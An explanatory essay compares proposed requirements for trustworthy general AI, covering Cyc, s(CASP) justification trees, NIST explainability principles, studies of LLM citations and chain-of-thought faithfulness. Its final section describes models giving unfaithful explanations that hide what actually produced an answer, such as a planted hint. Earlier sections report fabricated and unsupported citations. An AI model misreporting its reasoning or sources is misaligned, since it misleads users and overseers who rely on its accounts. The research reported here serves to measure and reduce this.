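# Requirements for trustworthy general AI: explanation, deduction and related capacities, compared with the standards for human experts

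## What a list of requirements for trustworthy AI contains

General AI means a machine that could do most of the intellectual work people do, rather than a single task such as chess or spam filtering. There is no agreed test for when such a machine is reliable enough to use in medicine, law or finance, where a wrong answer can do serious damage, so several groups of researchers have listed what it would need. The best-known list, in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), has sixteen items, called desiderata. Lenat and Marcus wrote it with two very different kinds of program in mind, and the items are hard to follow without some idea of both.

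A large language model (LLM) is the kind of program behind ChatGPT. It is a neural network, a very large set of numbers that developers adjust by training it on an enormous body of text until it is good at continuing a text. They usually train it further to answer questions, reason and use tools. Its information about the world is implicit in those numbers, not stored as a list of statements that people could read and correct.

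A symbolic system stores its knowledge as a list of statements in a formal language, a notation with fixed grammar and meaning, and derives conclusions from them by stated rules. Given that countries have borders and that Andorra is a country, it derives that Andorra has borders. It can show which two statements it used, but somebody has to supply the statements.

Cyc, which the computer scientist Doug Lenat started in 1984, is an attempt to write down all of common sense as axioms, statements that the system takes as given. Its staff read ordinary prose and look for what the writer assumes the reader already knows. In "The horse went into the barn while its head was still wet", readers take "its" to mean the horse's, but if "head" is changed to "roof", they take it to mean the barn's. The staff write down the knowledge this requires (horses have heads, barns have roofs), generalize it as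 far as it still holds, such as to "animals have heads", and enter the result as an axiom. Almost all of these axioms are only default-true, meaning that they hold unless there is a known exception, like the many-headed hydra. By 2023 Cyc had tens of millions of hand-written statements, which Lenat and Marcus estimate took 2,000 person-years.

People disagree about how much Cyc achieved. In a tribute after Lenat's death, Marcus called it neither a success nor a failure, but a pioneering experiment that never fully came together. Liu, in *Cyc*, is harsher, writing that after 200 million dollars there is still no evidence of general intelligence. Tsai (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, quotes a passage from Liu's essay that recalls Lenat's original forecast that once people had primed the system by hand, it would learn by reading and run its own scientific experiments. Outsiders can do little to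 settle the dispute because Cyc is proprietary. Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025), in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, note that the open version, OpenCyc, gave access to only a small fraction of the knowledge base.

### What "trustworthy" means here

"Trustworthy" has a fairly narrow sense in these lists. Lenat and Marcus say a general AI needs the sixteen capabilities if people are to trust it where errors have serious consequences. They add in a footnote that calculators and calendar apps lack almost all sixteen but are still perfectly useful, because everyone understands what to trust them with. This implies that the long list of demands comes from generality. Users learn what a narrow tool does and use it only for that. A machine that will answer anything has no such boundary, so in place of that familiarity it has to give users reasons they can check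 and some sign of where its competence ends.

The paper's evidence against LLMs consists of failures by particular systems more than three years ago, which don't show how often current models fail in the same way. In early 2023 a physician asked ChatGPT for the source of an unexpected answer and got a reference to a nonexistent article, with a real journal and the names of real authors. A court sanctioned lawyers who had cited six cases that ChatGPT had invented. Asked about *Romeo and Juliet*, ChatGPT stated that Romeo kills himself at the end and then that there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. Lenat and Marcus concluded that training a model to produce plausible text yields text that is plausible but not necessarily correct, and this diagnosis has held up better than the examples. Developers have since added training that rewards correct answers where a program can check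 them, so the diagnosis still applies, but less strongly.

### The sixteen desiderata

Lenat and Marcus number their items straight through, without headings. They fall fairly naturally into five groups.

| Group | Desideratum | What the AI should be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Giving reasons | 1. Explanation | Recount the reasoning behind any answer, down to first principles, with the source of each piece of knowledge |
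| | 10. Pro and con arguments | Set out and weigh the case for and against each answer when none is clearly right |
| Drawing conclusions | 2. Deduction | Draw the conclusions that the premises guarantee, and notice blatant contradictions and redundancies |
| | 3. Induction | Generalise from known cases, and judge how long a fact is likely to stay true |
| | 4. Analogy | Reason from one thing to another that looks unrelated |
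| | 5. Abduction | Infer the hypothesis that best explains an observation |
| | 7. Quantifier-fluency | See that "every Swede has a king" means one king, and "every Swede has a mother" many mothers |
| | 8. Modal-fluency | Reason about what people hope, believe or plan, and about what is possible or necessary |
| | 9. Defeasibility | Revise earlier beliefs and answers when new information arrives |
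| Understanding people and contexts | 6. Theory of mind | Judge what the other person knows and wants, and pitch the answer to suit |
| | 11. Contexts | Keep track of where, when and for whom a statement holds |
| | 13. Explicit ethics | Follow ethical principles that everyone affected can inspect |
| Knowing oneself | 12. Meta-knowledge and meta-reasoning | Know what it knows, where that came from, and how good it is at the task in hand |
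| Practical fitness | 14. Sufficient speed | Answer as fast as the use requires |
| | 15. Sufficiently lingual and embodied | Use language, senses and movement as far as the use requires |
| | 16. Broadly and deeply knowledgeable | Have common sense, and find and understand further facts when needed |

The list has sixteen items, but the number depends on how the capacities are grouped. Lenat and Marcus remark that theory of mind, contexts, and pro and con arguments could all count as kinds of meta-reasoning, and they leave out planning and learning because they see these as combinations of other items. Jokes appear under item 12, while a footnote mentions a sense of humour as a possible addition.

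The list also has no pass marks. The standard is usually ordinary human competence. A system should deduce as deeply as people generally reason, and its speed and language need only be sufficient. The standard for explanation is higher than the one people mostly hold each other to, on the grounds that science and grave decisions about health or money already require it.

The paper does not argue item by item that each capability is necessary. The authors chose those they considered most often important, and some affect trust much more directly than others. An AI that was poor at analogies, and knew it, would be less useful but not obviously less safe to rely on, whereas one that could not tell its guesses from its knowledge would be dangerous however good its analogies were. Explanation, defeasibility and meta-knowledge therefore seem to matter more for trust than their share of the list,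 three items out of sixteen, suggests.

Item 13 covers ethics. Lenat and Marcus want a core of principles, such as not lying and not causing harm, but they expect the principles to conflict (a doctor who resets a dislocated shoulder hurts the patient) and they expect no universal agreement on the content. Different groups would use different versions, each inheriting from a more general one and revising it. Everyone the AI affects must be able to know and inspect the ethics it currently applies. Lenat and Marcus count this among the very few tenets that should never change, as part of a small permanent "contract" between an AI and its users. The contract also includes keeping promises and confidences, with exceptions such as a danger to life or a subpoena. In a symbolic system, people can inspect the same rules that the program applies. The developer of an LLM can publish the principles used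 in training, but that text is separate from the numbers that produce the answers, so reading it does not establish that the model follows it.

### Four principles from a standards body

Two years earlier the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's measurement agency, had published a much shorter list. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, deal only with explanation and treat accuracy, safety, privacy, fairness and the rest as separate ingredients of trust. They accept that some systems need no explanations at all. For those that do, they propose four principles:

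- **Explanation:** the system supplies evidence or reasons for its output, or for the process behind it.
- **Meaningful:** the intended audience can understand the explanation.
- **Explanation accuracy:** the explanation correctly reflects how the system arrived at its output.
- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions its designers planned for, and only when it has enough confidence in its output.

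A system could satisfy the principle of explanation alone with a reason that is both false and unintelligible. The other principles are meant to rule that out. Phillips and colleagues also distinguish explanation accuracy from decision accuracy, which is whether the output is right. A program that screens loan applications might refuse the right people but misreport why, or accurately explain how it reached a bad decision. In 2021, there were standard measures of decision accuracy, but measures of explanation accuracy were still being developed. One method for image classifiers is to gradually delete the pixels that the explanation marks as important. If the classifier's score hardly changes, the explanation identified the wrong pixels.

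The NIST paper identifies little work on evaluating knowledge limits. It gives the example of a program that names bird species. If shown an apple, which is outside its domain, the program should report that it finds no bird. A blurred bird is within its domain, but the program has too little confidence to name the species, so it should report that there is a bird and that the picture is too poor to identify it.

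The principles can pull against each other. A full account of a complicated process may be accurate and useless to the person who asked, and a short one may be clear because it omits most of what happened. Phillips and colleagues let the audience and purpose decide, much as a neuroscientist describes the same finding differently to a colleague and to an undergraduate. They also warn that explanations carry risks of their own. A series of them can expose a company's trade secrets, and an inaccurate one can lead a human examiner who relies on it, for instance in comparing two faces, into a wrong decision. (They apply the four principles to human experts as well, who do not come out of it especially well.)

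NIST's list adds one substantive requirement to Lenat and Marcus's sixteen desiderata: explanation accuracy. Lenat and Marcus already ask that an AI give reasons, fit them to the listener, and know its limits. With a system like Cyc in mind, they hardly needed a separate item for accuracy, because the chain of derivation that produces Cyc's answer also serves as the explanation. An LLM can write a justification that had no part in producing its answer, so a list meant to cover LLMs has to include explanation accuracy explicitly.

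### Abilities and grounds for trust

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which Marcus co-authored, contains a similar-looking list with a different purpose. It defines artificial general intelligence as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The list has ten broad abilities, including general knowledge, working memory, visual processing and speed, and each counts for 10% of a total score. They come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists derived from a century of test results.

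Deduction, which falls under "on-the-spot reasoning", gets 2%, the same as history and the same as rhythm and musical judgement combined. Precision of recall, which means avoiding hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), gets 4%. The authors chose equal weights for breadth, not because they think deduction hardly matters, and they allow that other weightings would be reasonable.

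On this scale, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. These are 2025 figures, and both models have since had successors. GPT-5 received the full 2% for deduction and none of the 4% for hallucinations, so a system could fail the hallucination test completely and still score 96%. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead. For example, a system that scored 90% but had no long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

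This may be a sound definition of general intelligence, but it was not designed for deciding when to rely on an answer. None of the ten abilities requires a system to trace a conclusion to its sources or open its ethics to inspection. A model earns full marks for deduction by solving a certain kind of logic puzzle. A patient or a judge needs to know whether a particular conclusion follows from true premises, and a good average score is only partial evidence of that. The sixteen desiderata mix abilities, such as analogy and speed, with grounds for trust, such as provenance and inspectable ethics.

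### Sixteen plus two, and the question of who grades

Tudor, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning*, adopt the sixteen requirements and add two. They focus on s(CASP), an open-source logic programming system that answers a query by building a proof, which it can display as an explanation. The first addition, inconsistency detection, is that an AI should be able to hold and enforce rules about what cannot be true together, such as that nobody sits and stands at the same time. The second, multiple possible worlds, is that an AI should be able to reason about both reality and, for example, a cartoon world where fish talk, without mixing them up.

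It is debatable how new these two additions are. Item 2 of the original list already includes noticing contradictions, as Tudor and colleagues acknowledge in their summary of it, although stating forbidden combinations in advance is a somewhat stronger demand. Possible worlds overlap heavily with item 11, contexts, and both use the talking fish as their example. Both additions are also native features of s(CASP).

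Tudor and colleagues then grade three approaches against all eighteen items.

| Approach | Fully met | Partly met | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc | 7: explanation, deduction, abduction, modal-fluency, defeasibility, pro and con arguments, contexts | 5: induction, analogy, ethics, inconsistency detection, possible worlds | 6: theory of mind, quantifier-fluency, meta-knowledge, speed, language and embodiment, breadth of knowledge |
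| Deep learning (including LLMs) | 4: theory of mind, modal-fluency, defeasibility, language and embodiment | 5: deduction, induction, analogy, speed, breadth of knowledge | 9: explanation, abduction, quantifier-fluency, pro and con arguments, contexts, meta-knowledge, ethics, inconsistency detection, possible worlds |
| s(CASP) | 17: everything except analogy | 1: analogy | None |

The result warrants considerable caution. Two of the graders, Joaquín Arias and Gopal Gupta, helped design s(CASP). The graders did not test the three approaches on a common set of questions; they based each grade on a paragraph of argument and whatever applications exist. They write that they can hardly verify whether Cyc is explicitly ethical, because they had no access to it. Their evidence on LLMs comes mostly from studies published in 2023 and 2024.

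Some of the table's grades conflict with the paper's text. Cyc fails on breadth of knowledge and s(CASP) passes, yet the conclusion lists as future work building a large foundation of common sense "like Cyc already possesses". According to the conclusion, s(CASP) also needs to run faster before it can count as truly reliable, but the table gives it full marks for speed. According to the text, both Cyc and LLMs have a limited form of meta-knowledge, but the table records none. The marks for s(CASP) on theory of mind and language come from chatbots that use an LLM to produce the dialogue. Comparing such a hybrid with an LLM alone is a fair argument for hybrids but a poor way to rank their parts.

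Quantifier-fluency gets the oddest treatment, because the two papers both list it but define it differently. For Lenat and Marcus, it means distinguishing "everyone has the same king" from "everyone has their own mother", which logic does through the order of "for every" and "there exists". Tudor and colleagues redefine it as the ability to cope with ambiguous or missing information, such as uncertainty about whether a family's papers are valid. Cyc fails under this new definition, even though its formal language has the nested quantifiers that the original item calls for.

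Lenat's assessment of Cyc is open to the same objection. He had founded the project and led it for four decades when he wrote that it had engineering solutions for each of the sixteen elements. The paper discusses only some of them, using descriptions and examples but no benchmark. It does report that Cyc's knowledge is often not broad or deep enough and that its command of English falls short of a chatbot's. Marcus did not found Cyc, but by his account he was the junior partner on the manuscript, helping to polish what both men knew would probably be Lenat's last paper. The paper proposes combining the two kinds of system, so its argument depends somewhat less on the claim that Cyc alone meets the list.

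Tudor and colleagues report one external assessment, a certificate under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation for a guide to dosing the drug clozapine that the Finnish company Forsante built with s(CASP). The certificate covers only that product and does not change the eighteen grades.

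## How an answer is traced back to its grounds

Explanation comes first among the sixteen desiderata. The short paragraph that Lenat and Marcus devote to it makes four demands, and a system can meet some of them without the others:

- recount the line of reasoning behind any answer;
- answer a series of "Why is that?" questions with more and more basic knowledge, until the chain reaches first principles or truths that the system takes as given;
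- know the provenance (the source) of every fact and rule of thumb in the chain;
- keep the account as short as the situation allows, leaving out what the listener already knows or has no time for.

A chatbot that lists five web pages under its answer attempts to give provenance but does not show its reasoning. A textbook proof sets out every step, usually without giving the source of the axioms.

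### From a first step to a smile

Lenat and Marcus work through a small example in which a person sees their daughter take her first step. They ask whether that person is smiling and, if so, why.

Before a symbolic system can answer, somebody has to put the situation into logic. There is a person, a daughter of that person, and an event. The person sees the event, the event is a walk, the daughter performs it, and there is no earlier event in which she walked. (The last clause is how the formal language expresses "first".) None of this mentions smiling, so the system also needs some common sense to bridge the gap. Lenat and Marcus supply six rules of thumb:

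- People love their children.
- A person's daughter is one of their children.
- Anyone who sees an event knows who is doing what.
- For a person, taking a first step is a significant achievement.
- Learning that someone you love has achieved something significant makes you happy.
- People smile when something makes them happy.

The program represents each rule as a formula. The rule about loving children is (∀x)(∀y)((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y)), which means that if x is a person and y is x's child, then x loves y.

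The program then adds the opposite of the conclusion it is testing, namely that the person is not smiling. It combines statements two at a time, matching the variables in one with the terms in another, and adds each result to its stock. Lenat and Marcus spell out the opening combinations and leave about half a dozen more to the reader. With the gaps filled in, the chain runs roughly like this:

| Statements combined | Result |
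|---|---|
| A daughter is a child; people love their children | People love their daughters |
| People love their daughters; the facts | This person loves this daughter |
| Anyone who sees an event knows who is doing what; the facts | The person knows that the daughter is walking |
| A first step is a significant achievement; the facts | The daughter has achieved something significant |
| The person loves her and knows what she did; it is significant; such news makes people happy | The person is happy |
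| The person is happy; happy people smile | The person is smiling |
| The person is smiling; the person is not smiling | Contradiction |

The program takes the facts and the six rules as given, so it rejects the statement it had added for the sake of argument, and the answer is yes. Reading the same chain backwards answers "Why?". The person is smiling because they are happy, and happy because someone they love has achieved something. They love her because she is their daughter, daughters are children, and people love their children. Each further "why" leads to a more general statement, until the questioner reaches a rule or the description of the scene.

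A contradiction shows that at least one statement is false, but not which one. All six rules hold only by default, so a parent who bursts into tears would be an exception to one of them, not a logical impossibility. Lenat and Marcus therefore call the result a strong argument, not a proof, and they warn that errors build up over long chains. Cyc often produces arguments of a hundred steps. If each step held 99% of the time, independently of the rest, all hundred would hold together only about 37% of the time.

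Writing out the chain lets a reader find steps to doubt, and this chain has a weak one. As worded, the rules establish that the parent knows the daughter is walking, but not that the parent knows it is her first time. A parent who wrongly believed she had walked at nursery the day before would see the same event without learning of a milestone. The argument needs a seventh rule, and anyone who reads it through can work out what that rule should be.

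Cyc keeps a trace of every argument it makes, including the provenance of each fact and rule, and translates it into English that Lenat and Marcus concede is rather stilted. The provenance may offer little support for a rule, though. Cyc's staff found many of the rules by introspection, so the recorded source of "people love their children" is presumably a staff member who found it plausible. That record identifies whom to question about the rule, but it isn't evidence that parents love their children.

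A chain of reasoning can also produce new predictions to test. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, researchers had statistical links between patients' mutations and diseases, but most were noise. Cyc looked for a causal path that could account for a given link. One path started from a mutation next to a gene whose protein could catalyse a certain reaction and led, about ten steps later, to disturbed bone resorption and early osteoporosis. The path also implied that the patient would have slightly raised levels of active vitamin D, which the researchers could check in the patient database. Lenat and Marcus do not report how many such predictions held.

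### Justification trees

Cyc is closed to outsiders, but anyone can run s(CASP) and look at its explanations. To answer a query, s(CASP) works backwards. It finds a rule whose conclusion matches the query, treats that rule's conditions as new queries, and continues until it reaches facts. The record of a successful search is the justification tree.

Arias, Carro and colleagues (2020), in *Justifications for Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming*, show the method on a toy program for an eye clinic. The patient, Peter, is a short-sighted student who likes sports and is afraid to touch his eyes. The query is whether he should have an intraocular lens, which a surgeon implants in the eye. In plain English, the tree comes to this:

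- Peter should have an intraocular lens, because
  - he needs a corrective lens, because
    - he is short-sighted, and
    - laser surgery is not an option, because
      - money is tight, because he is a student and there is no evidence that his parents are rich;
  - glasses are not an option, because he cares about practicality, because he likes sports; and
  - contact lenses are not an option, because he is afraid to touch his eyes.

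The advice is a little odd, and the tree shows why. Peter's finances exclude laser surgery, but no rule covers the cost of the implant, which also requires surgery. A doctor who saw only the final recommendation might have suspected a mistake without being able to locate it.

Someone may also ask why the answer is no. If the query is whether Peter should have laser surgery, the search fails and leaves no proof to display. As Tudor and colleagues describe, s(CASP) then justifies its answer by proving the negated query, using a second set of rules, called dual rules, that it generates from the original program. It assumes that the listed rules are the only ways to establish a conclusion, so the conclusion fails exactly when every one of those rules fails, and a rule fails when at least one of its conditions does. The program has a single rule for laser surgery, with three conditions: the patient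 is short-sighted, money is not tight, and he is not already getting a corrective lens. Peter's money is tight, so the rule fails, which proves "no laser surgery".

Another condition is not met, because he is getting a corrective lens, but the tree leaves this out. Arias and colleagues designed the tree to contain only what the answer needs, which keeps it short. However, it can mislead a reader who wants to know what would change the answer, because removing the one reason shown may not be enough. The researchers suggest making a list of every derivation an option for users who will accept a longer search.

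Their larger test is an adviser for chronic heart failure that encodes nearly 80 pages of rules. For one patient it recommends ACE inhibitors, a common class of heart drug. The tree lists the stage of the disease and a measured ejection fraction of 0.35 (the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat). It also lists that there is no evidence that the patient has a history of angioedema, a dangerous swelling, or that she is pregnant or plans to be. Those lines are useful to a doctor because "no evidence" might mean a negative test or that nobody asked. In s(CASP) a programmer can also require positive evidence that a statement is false, which changes the wording of the explanation. Generating the tree made the program at most 15% slower.

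The remaining requirement is that an explanation suit the listener. In s(CASP), a programmer can attach an English phrase to each kind of statement, and there are three levels of detail, from selected conclusions up to the complete tree. Someone has to choose the level because the program has no model of who is asking. Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith (2020), in *Towards the Role of Theory of Mind in Explanation*, describe what such a model would have to do. In one example, Mary shares a house with Bob and Tom. The roof has a hole, it rained in the night, and the floor is wet. Bob knows about the hole, but he sleeps in a windowless room and missed the rain. Tom has been away and noticed the rain on his way home, but he hasn't heard about the hole. Mary therefore explains the wet floor to Bob by mentioning the rain and to Tom by mentioning the hole.

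Shvo and colleagues turn this into a definition, in which α explains β to a listener if, after revising their beliefs to include α, the listener believes β and their beliefs are still consistent. The definition allows for listeners who start out ignorant or mistaken, but it does not require α to be true. If Mary told Bob that a pipe had burst and he believed her, that would count as an explanation even if no pipe had burst. An explanation can therefore suit its audience without providing valid grounds for the answer.

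### Where the whys may stop

A questioner can respond to any reason with another "why?". Sextus Empiricus, a Greek sceptic of around the second century AD, recorded an argument, usually credited to a certain Agrippa, that a chain of reasons can go in only three ways. It continues for ever, returns to a claim it was supposed to support, or stops at a claim for which nobody offers a reason. The sceptics thought none of these chains justifies anything.

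Aristotle had already defended stopping the chain of reasons, holding that we know some truths without demonstration and that all demonstration starts from them. Philosophers call this view foundationalism. The worry is that if one person may stop without a reason, an opponent may stop at the opposite claim. Foundationalists usually reply that good stopping points have some feature, such as being self-evident or directly observed. Critics then ask why claims with that feature should be true, which restarts the chain. The more modest foundationalists of recent decades claim only that basic beliefs are reasonable to hold until something counts against them, not that they are certain.

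Coherentists think beliefs support one another rather than forming a chain, and that a belief is justified by how well it fits with the rest. The standard objection is that a good novel is coherent too. Cyc has a Star Wars context in which it can name several Jedi and a real-world context in which there are none, and internal consistency would not show which of the two describes the world. Laurence BonJour wrote one of the best-known defences of coherentism in the 1980s but later returned to foundationalism. A few philosophers, including Peter Klein, accept an endless chain of reasons and require only that a further reason always be available, but this is not much help in designing a program, which has to stop at some point.

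Lenat and Marcus are asking for a foundationalist machine, one that traces its answers back to first principles and "given" ground truths. Its foundationalism is modest, since almost every axiom in Cyc holds only until somebody finds an exception. Maintaining the knowledge base is also partly coherentist, because a software tool alerts the staff when a new axiom seems to contradict the old ones.

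Circular justifications also occur in practice. In another of Arias and colleagues' examples, Bob goes to the opera on any day for which there is no evidence that he stays at home, and stays at home on any day for which there is no evidence that he goes to the opera. On Mondays he always stays at home. When asked which days Bob goes to the opera, s(CASP) answers any day except Monday. Its justification for Tuesday is that he goes because there is no evidence that he stays at home, and there is no such evidence because he goes to the opera. The program detects this loop and labels the step "it is assumed that". The label matters because the opposite assumption would be just as consistent. With six free evenings there are 2⁶ = 64 consistent versions of Bob's week, and clingo, a solver that works out complete solutions instead of starting from the query, returns all 64. The circular justification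 therefore shows that Bob could be at the opera on Tuesday but gives no reason to expect him there.

Where an explanation can acceptably stop depends on the field. In arithmetic it is fairly clear. If S(b) is the number after b, two rules define addition: a + 0 = a, and a + S(b) = S(a + b). Then 2 + 2 = S(2 + 1) = S(S(2 + 0)) = S(S(2)) = 4. The explanation can stop at a + 0 = a because that rule is part of what "plus" means. The few truths that Lenat and Marcus accept as exceptionless are mostly of this sort: sums of integers, the spelling of a word, the rules of chess. They add that even the rules of chess are only today's rules, since the 75-move rule dates from 2014.

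Common-sense reasoning has no such natural stopping point. Suppose someone asks why Bullwinkle the Moose and Mickey Mouse are not the same individual. Cyc answers using the Linnaean classification and one rule: any two groups are separate unless one falls within the other. Storing every fact of this kind individually would take more than 10²⁰ entries. Storing rules such as "no moose is a mouse" would take around a hundred million, even for just the 10,000 most common types of living thing. Cyc's single rule is more basic than these, but a biologist could still ask why it holds. Cyc's staff stopped there for an engineering reason, which was that one rule could replace a hundred million. Rules that sound undeniable are not safe stopping points either. For example, if everyone without exception had a biological mother who was an older, different person, there would already have been infinitely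 many people.

In an empirical field, the chain of reasoning ends in observations. The tree for the heart patient goes back to a measurement and to the recommendations that the program encodes. If the doctor asks why ACE inhibitors suit that stage of the disease, the answer is that trials found them to help, but the tree does not include those trials and more deduction would not supply them. Whether to accept the recommendation then depends on who ran the trials, how and when, so a doctor who asks for first principles needs this provenance instead.

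### Sources in the answers of language models

An LLM does not store its knowledge as separate statements to which sources could be attached. Developers work around this with retrieval. A search program fetches documents and adds their text to the model's input, and the model writes an answer with links. "Deep research" agents repeat this many times and produce a long report. *When fluency outpaces provenance* (Peng and Feng, 2026) separates three questions about the resulting citations: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose.

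Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested whether the web pages that ten models and agents linked to in answers to 100 research questions had ever existed. When a link failed, they looked for a copy of the page in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and counted the link as invented if they found none. The share of invented links ranged from 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search to 13.3% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research agent. Rao and colleagues call these figures lower bounds, but the true rates could be lower, because a real page that the archive never copied would also count as invented.

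Failure rates also varied by subject. In a second test, with 168,021 links from three models, 4.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links in mathematics failed, compared with 17.4% in healthcare and medicine. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* found similar variation in literature reviews by the older GPT-4o, which fabricated 35 of 176 references overall. The share was 1 in 35 for a general review of major depression and 11 in 24 for a specialised review of binge eating disorder.

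The problem of dead links looks largely fixable. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests links, and the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1 and to under 1% for the other two. The tool could not classify another 10 to 20% of links, mainly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visitors, though most of those pages were live. The model also has to act on the tool's results. GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, ran the checks but kept proposing the same bad links.

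Support is harder to check because somebody has to read the source. In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) automated this reading for medicine with a pipeline called SourceCheckup. They describe the method in detail in an earlier version of the study, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024). GPT-4 writes a question from a medical web page, and the model under test answers it and lists its sources. GPT-4 then splits the answer into single statements and compares every statement with every source. A statement passes if at least one source supports it, and an answer passes only if all its statements do. To test GPT-4's judgments, three doctors judged 284 pairs of statement and source. GPT-4 agreed with their majority view 88% of the time, more often than the doctors agreed with one another on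 average.

The 2025 version covers seven models, 800 questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited, and some were contradicted by them. GPT-4o with web search did better, but about 30% of its statements were still unsupported, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. The test is lenient in one respect, because a statement passes if any source in the answer supports it, even if the link beside it goes to a different source. An unsupported statement may still be true, but the reference given to the reader does not establish it.

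Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, ran a broader test with 14 models and 130 research queries. They scored each citation on whether the link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it backed the facts in the claim. Six of the models give a fair idea of the results:

| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
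| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

All of these models score well in the columns that a hurried reader could check by clicking the links. GPT-5.4 never gave a dead link, but fewer than half of its citations supported the claim. These models now have successors, so the percentages will have gone out of date faster than the gap between the columns.

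When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls (searches and similar actions) from 2 to 150, support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers suspect that the models mix up facts from too many sources. That is plausible, but the scoring may explain some of the drop. A citation at the end of a passage counts for all the uncited sentences before it, and a claim fails if the LLM judge is uncertain. If longer searches lead to longer passages per citation, the models would lose marks for sentences the citation was never meant to cover.

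In a small experiment, *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) tested a research agent small enough to run on a personal device and varied its "exposure", roughly how much of each source the model gets to read. With more exposure, the share of cited claims that the source supported rose from 0.45 to 0.58. The share was also 0.58 when the researchers supplied the correct sources in place of the ones the agent had found. Together with the results on search depth, this suggests that reading a few sources properly improves support more than collecting many, although the models are too different for a firm conclusion. For medicine, *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* proposes another approach, checking each claim in a finished answer separately.

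These studies did not measure whether the source was adequate for the reader's purpose. A page can exist and support the claim but be ten years out of date, or report on patients very different from the one asking. Peng and Feng also suspect that a row of links leads people to stop checking, particularly when checking requires a subscription, a second language or medical training. They have no data on this, but if they are right, citations that look good but don't support the claim are worse than no citations.

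Even a correct citation may have played no part in producing the answer, because an LLM can write a sentence from what it learned in training and attach a suitable page afterwards. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents take most of their links from search results but supply others from the model's memory, and that both groups include invented links.

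## Whether the explanation given is the reasoning that was used

A justification tree in s(CASP) records the search that produced the answer. If the program had not found a rule that excludes glasses, it would not have recommended the implant for Peter. A badly worded English phrase could still make the printed tree misleading, even though the underlying steps are the ones the program used.

Whether an LLM's explanation gives the reasoning it used is an open question. The model computes each word from the text so far, including the words of its explanation. Reasons that it writes after the answer cannot have contributed to the answer. Most current models first write out intermediate steps, which researchers call a chain of thought. The model then computes its answer from text that includes these steps, so they can affect the answer and often improve it. However, that text also includes the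 question. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes a route from the question through the chain of thought to the answer from a shortcut that goes straight from the question to the answer. The chain of thought can look just as convincing when the model takes the shortcut.

### Plausible, correct and faithful explanations

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, use a school problem as an illustration: find the perimeter of a right-angled triangle whose shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. The answer is 30 cm. Suppose that the text given to the model also happens to include a note with the answer, and that the model answers "30". It could explain this in several ways:

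- By Pythagoras's theorem the long side is 13, and 5 + 12 + 13 = 30.
- Half of 5 × 12 is 30.
- The note gave the answer as 30.

The Pythagorean explanation is correct. The explanation that takes half of 5 × 12 is wrong, because that gives the triangle's area, which happens to be the same number, though it may seem plausible to someone who has forgotten their geometry. An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the answer. Nobody can tell which of these two is faithful by reading them. If the model copied the note, the Pythagorean explanation is plausible and correct but unfaithful. If the model confused perimeter with area, the area explanation is faithful even though it is wrong.

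A reader who can check the Pythagorean explanation in full can rely on the answer however the model reached it. The explanation's faithfulness to the model's reasoning matters more when the reader cannot check everything, as with most medical advice. It also matters for predicting the next answer, since a model that copies notes will give a wrong answer when a note is wrong.

Faithfulness is roughly what Phillips and colleagues call explanation accuracy. Barez and colleagues break it into four conditions. Each step must make a difference, so that replacing it with its opposite would change the answer. The conclusion must depend on the reasoning. The reasoning must be complete, disclosing every critical factor but not necessarily every internal calculation. It must also be sound by the standards of logic or the relevant field. Soundness is a poor test of faithfulness, because a faithful report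 of unsound reasoning is itself unsound. Barez and colleagues concede that soundness is not strictly required, but then call all four conditions jointly necessary.

### The hint test

Researchers cannot simply look up what produced an LLM's answer, so the most common test plants a cause and checks whether the model mentions it:

1. Give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the same question again with a hint that favours a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor would choose it.
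3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of the explanations in those cases acknowledge the hint.

The score is

faithfulness rate = (switched answers that acknowledge the hint) ÷ (all answers that switched to the hinted option).

If a model answers 200 questions, switches to the hinted option on 50 and acknowledges the hint in 20 of those, its acknowledgment rate is 20/50 = 40%. The other 150 questions don't count, because the hint had no visible effect for the model to report. The rate doesn't measure how easily hints sway the model, so a model that rarely followed hints could have the same 40% rate and mislead far fewer people. In this example, 30 of the 200 explanations, or 15%, omit a decisive cause of the answer.

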